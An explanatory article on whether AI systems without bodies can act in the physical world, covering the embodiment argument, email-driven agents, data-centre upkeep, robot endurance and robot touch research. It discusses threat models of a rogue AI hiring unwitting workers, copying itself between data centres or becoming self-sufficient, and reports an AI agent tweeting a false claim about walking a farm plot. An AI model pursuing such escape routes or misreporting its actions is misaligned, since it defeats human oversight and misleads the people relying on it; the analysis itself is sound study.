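# Embodiment and physical capability as limits on AI systems acting in the world

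## The argument that an AI without a body cannot give itself one

In robotics and artificial intelligence, embodiment means having a physical machine through which a system senses the world and acts on it. Most AI that people use in 2026 has no such machine. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are very large files of numbers that do nothing until chips in a data centre run them. They output text, computer code, or signals that other devices can read. People built the data centre and pay for its electricity, and technicians replace its servers when they fail.

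Much scepticism about dangerous AI starts from the argument that a program with no power supply of its own, no hands and no practice with tools cannot build a body or keep one working, and so should be far less dangerous than the robots of fiction. The cartoonist Randall Munroe has used the idea for comedy, imagining a robot apocalypse that fails because the robots keep getting stuck. Engineers and physicists also hold versions of it, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

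An *actuator* is any device that turns a signal into physical motion or force, such as the motor that drives the wheels of a robot vacuum cleaner. A *manipulator* is an actuator that grips and moves objects, usually a robot arm with a gripper or hand on the end, like the arms that lift parts on a car assembly line. A *humanoid robot* is a general-purpose robot with arms and roughly human proportions, on legs or wheels, such as Pepper, the four-foot robot that SoftBank launched in 2014. In *teleoperation*, a person controls a robot from a distance, as when a hobbyist flies a camera drone from a handset.

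Production of the humanoid robot Pepper stopped in 2021 after 27,000 units, and the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* treats its fate as a warning about hardware. Each extra direction a limb can move in requires more motors and gears, which add bulk and cost and eventually break. A factory arm can stay in one place and run on mains power, but a humanoid has to carry a battery. Better AI doesn't remove these problems. The columnist expects AI to do most in machines that already exist, especially cars, because they already have steering and a power source and driving is almost entirely a matter of seeing. The software in a self-driving car therefore uses a body that people have already built.

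### The argument in steps

1. An AI system needs electricity, cooling and repairs, and it does not provide them for itself.
2. It can change the physical world only through actuators.
3. Building or repairing a body takes manipulators and skill with tools.
4. The AI has neither of its own.
5. So it cannot get a body unless it already has one or someone lends it one.

That conclusion does not depend on Premise 1, since a program that ran forever on free electricity would still have no body. Premise 1 is included because it supports a further point, that an AI which got rid of the people who maintain it would also be getting rid of itself.

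The boldest version of the argument is in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), where the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that a language model can tell a human to do things but cannot tell a robot to, since robots do not act by reading text. Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he had missed that code is a language too, and that models had learned to write it from start to finish with little help. A model that writes code can operate anything that code can operate. In Boise, Idaho, according to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*, the developer Martin DeVido plants tomato seedlings and leaves the watering to Claude, which sets the amount using soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera. Premise 2 still holds, but it rules out much less than it seemed to in 2023. Premise 3 is unaffected,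 because a watering system cannot pick up a screwdriver and a person still had to plant the seedlings.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee published a version of the argument in 2023, in his newsletter Understanding AI, that relies mainly on robots' lack of dexterity. Lee wrote that a rogue AI would start out with no control over manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. Robotics experts writing for the World Economic Forum (2018) had listed the lack of human-like hands first among five reasons why robots were not about to take over the world.

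Two sceptics reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. George Hotz, whose company comma ships a device about as complex as a mobile phone, insists in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that "You cannot take over the world with tokens", the fragments of text that a model produces. He complains mostly about delay. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, the cheap boat from China takes three weeks, and even in a factory where people are barely involved, a chip takes three months to make. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) objects that extinction scenarios treat the world as a computer to hack, or as a chessboard on which the cleverer player must win. Kaveh argues that hauling the material for a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that preparing a worldwide attack in secret would be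 logistically impossible.

These are good points about how fast a machine economy could grow, but they do not show that a program without a body must stay without one. An AI with excellent hands would face the same three-month wait for its chips, and Kaveh grants that a robot collective better than the best humans is possible.

All of this is separate from the claim that a mind needs a body to be intelligent. In The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that an AI with no stream of sensation from the real world will not grasp cause and effect the way a toddler does. He calls this a minority view and mentions a weaker alternative, in which an AI needs a body only to learn this once, and later minds inherit the lesson without needing bodies themselves. The computer scientist Mark Lee (2020) held that AI needs a robot body to understand emotions and develop a sense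 of self. Cecilia Laschi, a pioneer of soft robotics, told New Atlas that the human knee adapts to uneven ground mechanically, without using the brain, so the body handles some of what the brain would otherwise have to do. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin takes an intermediate position. She expects the industry to create full minds sooner or later but holds that mastery of the physical world must come from interacting with it. The numbered argument would stand even if Kelly were wrong about intelligence, because an intelligent system without hands still could not do manual work.

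### Needing a body to build a body

Premise 3 rests on a circular dependency. Building a body takes hands, and hands are part of a body, so the first body has to come from somewhere else. Repair poses a milder version of the same problem. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts describes a 2019 demonstration in which a Japanese group's research robot, PR2, tightened one of its own screws with a screwdriver. He notes that this works only for parts that are not critical. If the loose screw is in the wrist that holds the screwdriver, the robot can't tighten it. A second robot could, and Roberts suggests that the long-run answer may be a large colony whose members replace one another, though somebody would still have to make the colony.

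In the discussion under Timothy Lee's article, one participant compared the AI's position to that of Europeans landing in the Americas without modern tools or weapons, who would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. An AI with no body would start at a greater disadvantage, because those settlers would at least have had hands.

The argument shows only that an AI cannot start from nothing. It stops being an obstacle once a suitable machine is available. A car and a robot vacuum cleaner are both bodies of a kind, but neither can assemble a robot. The AI needs a manipulator it can use that is good enough to help make or repair another manipulator, as well as the necessary parts and skill.

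The argument also makes an exception for an AI that someone lends a body. People make machines available to software all the time, including the chips that AI models run on. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Gregory Stock (2026) recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, senior researchers urged a list of precautions that included forbidding AI to control external devices. Stock thinks this will obviously never happen, because companies bring AI into important processes as quickly as they can. A system that broke into the software of an automated factory could also use its machines without anyone's consent, so the conclusion should read "unless it has one, borrows one or steals one". Timothy Lee largely concedes this by proposing to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, since the protection would then come from a rule that people would have to keep.

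People can also lend an AI their own labor, which is better than lending it a machine. Premise 2 overlooks this and, read strictly, is false, because an email that persuades someone to dig a hole changes the physical world without an actuator. Counting a cooperative person as an actuator would repair premise 2 but cast doubt on premise 4, because an AI with money may be able to hire people by the hour. This is the main reply to the whole argument, and there is already a commercial example of it. Fortune (2026) reported that the businesses the company Andon Labs hands over to AI agents have no human decision-makers but employ people for the physical work.

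### Three conclusions and an agent with an inbox

People who use this argument tend to shift between three conclusions: that an AI without a body cannot act physically at all, that it cannot act without human cooperation, and that it cannot outlast humans. Evidence against one may not refute the others, so it helps to test each against the same case, an AI agent that can only send email and pay invoices.

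Something close to this agent exists. When Anthropic set up a version of Claude as the owner of a vending machine, its instructions stated that it was a digital agent and that Andon Labs staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee. According to Anthropic, the agent in the company's office shop had an email tool for requesting this labour.

Growing and selling corn is a harder test. The investor Fred Wilson had remarked that AI can write code but cannot affect the physical world. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein responded by creating Farmer Fred, an agent built on Claude, to get sweet corn grown and sold. Xu (2026), in *Can AI Grow Corn?*, found that the agent worked mostly by email. The seeds were in the ground in Iowa by 22 May, according to the agent's own log (Farmer Fred, 2026).

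So the claim that a program without a body cannot act physically is false, unless "act" means moving things with one's own equipment, in which case it is trivially true. The corn is only a modest counterexample, though. Dan Nelson, who planted it, is the nephew of one of Goldstein's human partners, and the agent's approaches to other farms had not succeeded when Xu wrote. One potential adviser would not trust a computer about soil, and Goldstein had to spend an hour on the phone explaining what the agent had already emailed.

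The email agent almost by definition cannot act without human cooperation, since somebody has to open its message and do the digging. Its log illustrates how poor a substitute email can be for being on site. Nelson asked about the status of the monitoring equipment, and in repeated checks between 8 and 15 June the agent ranked his question as a priority but took no action. On 12 June, it tweeted that it had been walking the plot every morning and that the seeds were waiting in its truck, although it had no body and the planting had taken place three weeks earlier.

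A more competent agent would do better, and the people who cooperate with it need not know whom they are helping. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers already take items off shelves and pack them as a machine directs, and would not know if a rogue AI were behind the orders. In his replies to readers, Timothy Lee focused on scale. He asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, that local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and that workers skilled enough to build killer robots would work out what they were building and report it. His argument seems right for armies, but it is much less reassuring about anything small enough to look like an ordinary order. An AI would also need less human cooperation wherever a company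 replaces the person who reads emailed orders with a machine that fills them unattended.

The argument's remaining conclusion is that an AI cannot outlast humans. If everyone died, nobody would read the email agent's messages and its payments would buy nothing. To escape that dependence, Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion, an AI would need to control a fully automated supply chain, from mining and refining through chips and data centres to robot manufacturing. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the result self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Smith thinks it is years away and expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world until then.

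This is the best supported of the three conclusions, but it offers less safety than people often assume. Dependence on humans would restrain only a system that valued its own survival and understood what it depended on. Smith still considers an army of robots highly unlikely in the near future. His main worry now is that a terrorist could use AI to design viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them. He worries less about AI shutting down the software in tractors and harvesters. The AI would not need a body of its own in either case, or need to survive the consequences. How long it would keep running without human maintenance depends on electricity, cooling and spare parts.

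## Power, cooling and repair

An AI model runs only while a data centre keeps its chips powered, cool and connected. The electricity normally comes from the public grid. When the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start, which then run until their tanks are empty. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. Fibre-optic cables and switches connect the servers to one another and to the outside world. Chips, drives and cables break, and somebody has to replace them.

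Several trades share the work of powering, cooling and repairing data centres. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) lists network technicians, cooling staff, electricians and server operators among the workers data centres need. Preventive maintenance can include replacing backup batteries, generators, servers and switches, according to *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023). Outside the building, power-station crews and line workers keep the grid running, and tanker drivers deliver diesel.

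Much of the minute-by-minute work is already automatic. Control systems start the generators and adjust the cooling, and software moves computing jobs off a broken server. So an AI system depends little on people for its upkeep over a few minutes, and more as the period lengthens.

### How often the hardware fails

Engineers measure reliability by the *mean time between failures*, the average time a machine runs before it breaks down and needs repair. Parts that rarely fail individually can still cause frequent failures in a large building that has many of them. If the link between a server and its network switch lasts five years on average, or about 44,000 hours, one of 100,000 such links will fail roughly every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate, in which the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 chips comes in less than half an hour.

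The best-known measurements come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of the stops. Training needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other stops.

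*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a more recent Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with nearly four for the Llama 3 run, counting eight GPUs to a server. Faults in the chips' high-speed memory had replaced faulty processors as the top cause. Processor faults had dropped to fourth, partly because Meta now isolates faulty chips aggressively.

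Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. Restarting everything took Meta up to ten minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful training. Meta's team raised that to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups, so that a fault takes one group offline while the others keep training.

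These numbers don't directly show how long a data centre could run without people. A faulty server still needs repair after it is taken out of a job, but many stops don't require a technician. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware cured 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Training is also unusually fragile because, in its standard form, it needs every chip to be working at once. A finished model can run as many separate copies, so a broken server reduces capacity without stopping the other copies.

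### A data centre with nobody in it

If the staff of an AI data centre left and nobody replaced them, while the grid and the rest of the economy carried on as usual, customers would probably notice nothing for the first few hours. The main danger in that time is a fault in a system the whole building shares, and a cooling fault leaves very little time to react. A megawatt of servers gives off a million joules of heat every second, and it takes about 1.2 million joules to warm 1,000 cubic metres of air by one degree Celsius. If the cooling failed in a room with that many servers and that much air, and only the air absorbed the heat, the temperature would rise by roughly a degree every second. Racks, walls and pipes absorb much of the heat too, so a real room warms more slowly, but its servers would still probably have to shut down within minutes.

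Backup cooling units exist to prevent this. Cooling caused only two of the nearly 700 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, but those buildings had people on hand who could repair a broken unit before its backup also failed.

Servers would fail one at a time over weeks and months. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with its own AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If a fraction *f* of the working machines fails each month and nobody repairs them, the share still working after *n* months is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

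| Time without repairs | Still working at 2% a month | Still working at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 95% |
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 3 years | 48% | 16% |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% |

This estimate is rough. It is too pessimistic if a restart fixes some of the failures, and too optimistic if a pump or transformer fails and takes down hundreds of servers. The switches that connect each rack matter less than one might expect. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of these switches at Alibaba had a critical error or crash each month, which would come to only 3% in five years.

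In Project Natick, Microsoft sealed servers in a capsule and left them under the sea for two years, where nobody could repair them. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The likely reasons are that the capsule held nitrogen instead of air and that nobody was inside to bump the equipment or pull on a cable.

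At that rate, more than 97% of the servers would still be working after five years. A modern AI cluster would probably do much worse. Nvidia's H100 chip, for instance, has memory errors about three times as often as the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Natick's failed servers also stayed out of service until Microsoft retrieved the capsule, and such losses could compound over a longer stay. A fair guess is that an AI data centre with reliable power and no staff would lose little capacity in the first months and a large part of it within a few years.

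The power supply probably wouldn't stay reliable, though, if the people outside the building disappeared as well, because nobody would deliver fuel to power stations or repair lines after a storm. No country has tried running its grid without staff, so any figure for how long it would last is guesswork. Once the grid failed, the data centre would have only the diesel in its tanks, enough for hours or days, even though its chips might have years of life left. A site with its own solar panels or hydroelectric dam could last longer, until some part of that supply broke.

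### Robot technicians in 2026

Companies want machines to do more of this work. Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on interviews by WIRED, describes them as slower than human technicians and still under supervision. One Meta worker thought a successful cable robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. In Ohio, machines from the Swiss company ABB push loose components back into place. A simpler device presses the power button on a Mac Mini.

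The same workers described more basic problems with Meta's inventory robots, which have difficulty with corners and cables and cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one because their cameras are greyscale. The robots also lose time to recharging, and people have to move some of them between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED that the field had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

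*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a robot arm at the chip company Analog Devices could unplug a fibre-optic cable, brush its tip on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The researchers trained each version of the control software on about 100 demonstrations per phase of the task, which people gave by remote control, and then ran 48 trials. With a single camera, the robot gripped and reinserted the cable 36% of the time. A second camera and better image processing raised that to 76%. Every other port on the board was empty because the two-fingered gripper could not work cleanly among closely spaced cables, which can be less than a millimetre apart in a real rack.

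Robots that only observe are further along. *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) lists patrols, environmental sensing and remote assistance among their current jobs. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece are now guarding* (Angelo, 2026) reported that four-legged robots were guarding some of the largest American data centers. These robots can find a problem, but a person usually still has to fix it.

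### Moving the software

An AI might escape a failing data centre by copying itself to another one. Yamakawa (2024) observes in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that software is easy to duplicate and store almost independently of any particular hardware, but must have some hardware to run on. Copies in ten cities protect an AI against a fire in one of them, but much less against a problem that affects all ten, such as the end of spare-part deliveries. Each data centre also has its own electricians and cooling staff, who may keep the machines running without knowing what is on them.

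Moving a data centre into space would not end its need for maintenance. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, modelled a one-megawatt data centre in orbit and estimated that it would need roughly 400 service operations a year, about 70 of them for parts that have failed or reached the end of their lives. The rest are planned replacements, some of which an AI could postpone if it accepted ageing hardware. The station would also need five to nine tonnes of supplies from Earth each year.

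Turyshev calculates that for such a station to work without a crew, the robots should fail at no more than about one operation in 1,000, even after retrying, changing tools and calling in another robot. At 400 operations a year, that allows one such failure every two and a half years. A robot that succeeds 76% of the time could in principle meet the target by making up to five attempts at each job, since the chance of five failures in a row would be about 0.0008. But this works only if each attempt is independent and a failure does no harm. A robot that misjudges a cable's position may misjudge it again, or bend the connector and make the next attempt harder.

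### How long a robot can work

A mobile robot has to carry its power supply. Its runtime is the energy in the battery divided by the power the robot draws, so a 2,000 watt-hour battery will run a 600-watt robot for three hours and 20 minutes. A bigger battery holds more energy, but its extra weight makes it run down faster, according to Hindustan Times.

Suppose a robot weighs *m* kilograms without its battery, the battery weighs *b* kilograms and stores *e* watt-hours per kilogram, and the robot draws *k* watts per kilogram of total weight. Its runtime in hours is then *eb* / [*k*(*m* + *b*)]. For easy arithmetic, the following examples assume a 50-kilogram body, 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 10 watts per kilogram. A 10-kilogram battery gives the three hours and 20 minutes above. Doubling the battery's weight raises the runtime by about 70%, to five hours and 43 minutes. A battery as heavy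 as the rest of the robot gives ten hours, and no battery of this type, however large, could reach 20. A real robot would gain less runtime from a larger battery than the formula predicts, because heavier limbs need stronger motors, which add more weight.

Faster charging is another way to get more work out of a robot. For Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, Agility Robotics (2026) specifies 90 minutes of running for every nine minutes of charging. At that ratio, the robot would be available 91% of the time, or nearly 22 hours a day. Agility promises slightly less, "more than 20 hours of productive work in a 24-hour day". The previous model, Digit 4, had a ratio of two to one, which gives 16 hours.

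These specifications are for a machine that customers do not have yet. Early access to Digit 5 with the new battery should begin in the first half of 2027. The battery's capacity and the number of charges it can survive are still unpublished, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica*.

A 99-minute cycle means 14 or 15 charges a day, or about 5,300 a year. If an ordinary lithium-ion battery lasted 1,000 charges, it would wear out in about ten weeks at that rate. The battery's maker, Nyobolt, also supplies the warehouse-automation company Symbotic (2025), which claims that the technology has at least ten times the cycle life of ordinary lithium-ion. With ten times the cycle life, the battery would last nearly two years. When Symbotic made the claim, it had used the batteries in production only since June 2025, and on a limited basis.

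### Wear

Robots need repair as well as recharging, because gears wear out and wires break. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for its Digit robots, but its announcement doesn't include the number of breakdowns, which is needed to calculate the mean time between failures. Published figures for this measure are hard to find for humanoid robots, so claims about their durability are difficult to check.

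Wires in a robot's joints eventually break from bending. The Brooklyn company Reflex, which makes a wheeled humanoid, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. An elbow that bent every two seconds without stopping would reach that number in about 15 months, while one that bent every ten seconds would take more than six years. A robot also has many wires and, like a large computing cluster, can fail when a single part does.

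In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about self-sufficient AI, Timothy Lee argues that durability is a large part of what separates a prototype from a useful worker. A human body can work for decades and heals a cut finger by itself. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week and then has to return to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If shipping and repair took two weeks, the robot would be at work a third of the time, and an employer would need three of them to fill one job.

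A machine's availability depends on how long repairs take as well as how often it breaks. Over the long run, the share of time it is available equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. If somebody on site could fit a new elbow motor in an hour, the robot that breaks every week would be available more than 99% of the time. It would still use 52 motors a year, which might make it a bad investment for a warehouse, but an AI trying to keep itself running might accept that expense.

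### Plugs, spare batteries and robot mechanics

Some of these limits apply only to robots that walk around. An arm bolted to the floor or sliding along a rail can run on mains power, and much of a data centre's equipment stands in straight rows that a rail could follow. According to Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres*, researchers at Microsoft propose a set of specialised robots with which a data centre could carry out its own repairs. They do not think a humanoid shape or a hand-like gripper suits most tasks there. A robot that has to move about can swap an empty battery for a full one. If each swap took two minutes, a robot with a 90-minute battery could work for more than 23 hours a day, provided that another battery was always charging.

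Robots that repair other robots would be a more complete answer. Timothy Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with ones that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he doubts that a thousand would be nearly enough. Hindustan Times reports that Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. Such a robot could presumably also replace another robot's elbow, and it would avoid the problem of the PR2 robot, which could not tighten a screw in the wrist that held the screwdriver.

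Even robots that were good mechanics would need spare parts. At IBM's failure rates, spare servers equal to a quarter of those in use would last about a year at 2% a month and five months at 5%. Careful salvage from dead machines could make them last longer. After that, the AI would need new chips, which would require a working chip factory and its entire supply chain.

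## Robot hands and the sense of touch

A spare elbow motor is useless unless something can install it, which takes both a manipulator and the skill to use it. Skill depends largely on software and training. A separate question is whether today's robot hands are good enough for a mechanic's work, even under competent control.

### Grippers, suction cups and fingers

Most factory robots have nothing that looks like a hand. Many have a *parallel-jaw gripper*, two fingers without joints that slide together and apart like the jaws of a vice. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that it is still the dominant kind of robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions. Other robots use suction cups. Compressed air rushing through a device called an ejector creates a partial vacuum, which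 holds the cup against a surface. Suction works so well on parcels that soft packaging and suction cups have changed to suit each other.

A *jointed hand* has fingers that bend. The human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move (Khamis, 2023, *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult*). A parallel-jaw gripper has one, so it can hold a screwdriver but can't roll it between its fingers. To change its grip, the robot has to put the tool down or use a second arm.

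Jointed hands have stayed out of factories partly because they wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers with the robustness, force and lifetime that real industrial work demands. The joints and wires of a hand that closes every five seconds around the clock have to survive 6.3 million cycles a year. Jointed hands are also expensive, at 20–30% of the expected cost of a humanoid according to Asian Robotics Review's *Mother Nature vs. Robotic Hands*. Tacta Systems (2026) claims that its new hand, with 15 independently driven joints, is reliable for "millions of cycles". At one cycle every five seconds, a hand would reach two million in less than four months. The company plans to put the hand to work in factories in early 2027.

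Factories also rarely need robot hands with fingers, because an engineer who knows which part will arrive, and which way up, can choose a gripper to suit it. The absence of jointed hands from assembly lines is therefore good evidence that they wear out, but much weaker evidence that they are needed to build machines.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Several makers of humanoid robots expect robots to learn manual skill from enormous numbers of examples, as neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write prose. Brooks, whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argued in September 2025 that robots won't learn it this way. He points out that engineers first built a front end for each of those networks, a stage that turns the raw signal into a form from which a network can learn.

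For speech, the front end typically boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. For images, it preserves the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, and the network's early layers detect the same patterns everywhere in the image, a design that imitates the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For text, it splits words into fragments from a stock of about 50,000 and converts each fragment into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Fragments that people use in similar ways get similar numbers.

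Touch has no such front end, which Brooks explains partly by history. Telephones, cameras and writing all carry something people can understand in another place or at another time, so engineers already knew which parts of a sound or picture to keep. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a fingertip feels, send it elsewhere and replay it on someone else's finger. Khamis, who co-founded a touch-sensor company, had similarly complained in 2023 that touch has no standard model like the camera's grid of pixels.

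Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoids, announced that they would train their robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. Such video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. Brooks concludes that the robots will not become dexterous, however much video the companies collect. He thinks more highly of experiments like one at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it about ten centimetres away. As the wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, sensors on the robot record the contact.

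He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. The usual method trains a network to map current sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) repeated his forecast from the previous year: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

### Numb fingertips and 17,000 receptors

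As evidence, Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, struggles to turn another one the right way round, and takes about four times as long to light it.

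The videos show how heavily people rely on touch, but the woman in them did light the match. She had learned the skill with normal fingertips, though, and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. When a reader asked whether a slow robot might still be useful because it could work around the clock, Brooks replied that robots would not learn the tasks at all, and that he was not arguing about speed. But the match test is mostly evidence about speed. Slowness, like frequent breakdowns, would matter less to an AI trying to keep itself running than to a factory owner.

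He also notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some robot hands now come close to the fingertip figure. For its Wave hand, Sharpa (2026) specifies 22 degrees of freedom, more than 1,000 sensing points per fingertip and a sensitivity of 0.02 newtons, about the weight of a two-gram object. Nvidia has chosen the hand for a humanoid design that it offers to researchers. Even with similar counts, the two aren't equivalent, because human receptors come in four types that respond differently to steady and changing pressure, and skin also senses temperature.

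The Economist reported in December 2026, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that the top robot hands match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. But they cannot match its sensitivity, according to Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University cited in the article. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. The Economist seems to use "dexterity" to mean range and control of movement. In a fuller sense, dexterity is the ability to handle varied objects with the right movement and force, and a hand with a poor sense of touch will be clumsy at some jobs however well it moves. Sharpa itself admits that general-purpose dexterity to rival people's is "still far off", according to Asian Robotics Review.

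Another reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He wrote that a system without touch cannot reach into a space it can't see, such as the inside pocket of a bag, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one. This claim is more precise than the one about matches, and engineers have since tested something close to it.

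### Trials with and without touch

At the Toyota Research Institute, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, taught a robot arm several jobs, one of which was to retrieve a marker pen from an opaque bag. The arm had a two-fingered gripper with inexpensive touch pads on its inner surfaces. The researchers trained one version of the software with the touch readings and another without them, using the same demonstrations. These are the success rates when the robot also had a camera on its wrist:

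| Job | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block | 60% | 60% |
| Placing a block with little clearance | 50% | 63% |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | 76% | 88% |
| Putting a straw through a cup lid | 43% | 65% |
| Retrieving a pen from an opaque bag | 50% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug in a socket | 33% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 47% | 65% |

Touch made no difference when the robot placed the rigid block, and the improvements on the other two placing jobs were small enough to be due to chance. It helped more when the robot had to line parts up precisely, work where it could not see or keep pressing on a surface. The robot retrieved the pen half the time with cameras alone, so Brooks's "cannot" looks too strong, although finding one pen is easier than choosing among several objects. Without the wrist camera, adding touch raised the success rate on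 the bag from 22% to 82%. Even with both a wrist camera and touch, the robot failed with the plug half the time, so lack of touch is not its only problem. The experiment used one robot, one kind of sensor and one learning method.

Brooks's claim about front ends has held up well in one respect, because simply adding touch readings to a model that learned from pictures can make it worse. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this on a robot with Sharpa hands lowered its average score from 17% to 6%. Similarly, *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method of adding touch scored 36%, compared with 45% for cameras alone.

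Both teams then got better results by designing a proper stage for the touch signal. Yuan's team, which included Sharpa employees, gathered about 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 kinds of touch sensor. Each kind has its own data format, so the researchers sorted the readings by the part of the hand they came from and trained a single model on all of them. After some further training, the model succeeded in 47% of trials on robots whose sensors were new to it, compared with 15% for a model that used only cameras. It inserted a USB plug in 30% of trials, while the camera-only model never succeeded.

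This is a start on the common format that Brooks and Khamis found missing, though it doesn't let a person feel the recording. Robots may also be able to process touch data with the input stage already built for images. The Toyota researchers fed their sensor readings to the network as small greyscale images. *Visible Touch* (2026) draws the direction and strength of each contact as arrows on the camera image, which raised success rates by an average of about 30 percentage points across four tasks.

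Niu and colleagues also provide the best test of Brooks's claim about video. They trained their model on almost 23,000 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of people using their hands, and then on 100 hours of robot data that included touch. After about 100 demonstrations of each task, the model averaged 65% on 12 delicate tasks, with partial credit for unfinished ones. The best rival model, which had learned from human video but had no touch, averaged 35%. On six of the tasks, leaving out touch lowered the new model's average from 65% to 42%, and leaving out the video lowered it to 34%. Brooks was right that video of hands leaves out something important, but the robot still learned a great deal from it.

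Even the full model scored only 47% at opening a lock and 35% at screwing in a light bulb. The researchers partly blame the hardware, because the sensors distort, their calibration varies from one device to the next, and the palm lacks dense sensing.

Some robots may need touch only while they are learning. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model with touch to train one that had only cameras. The resulting model succeeded in 72.5% of trials on four real-world tasks, compared with 50% for an ordinary camera model and 76% for the model with touch. With this approach, delicate touch sensors could stay in the laboratory while robots elsewhere used cheaper, tougher grippers. However, both the touch model and the one it trained succeeded in only 25% of trials with USB plugs.

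### Hooks, pincers and remote hands

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, rejects the idea that hardware is the bottleneck. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. The hook has no sense of touch, and Binder considers today's robot hands certainly better. People have also handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

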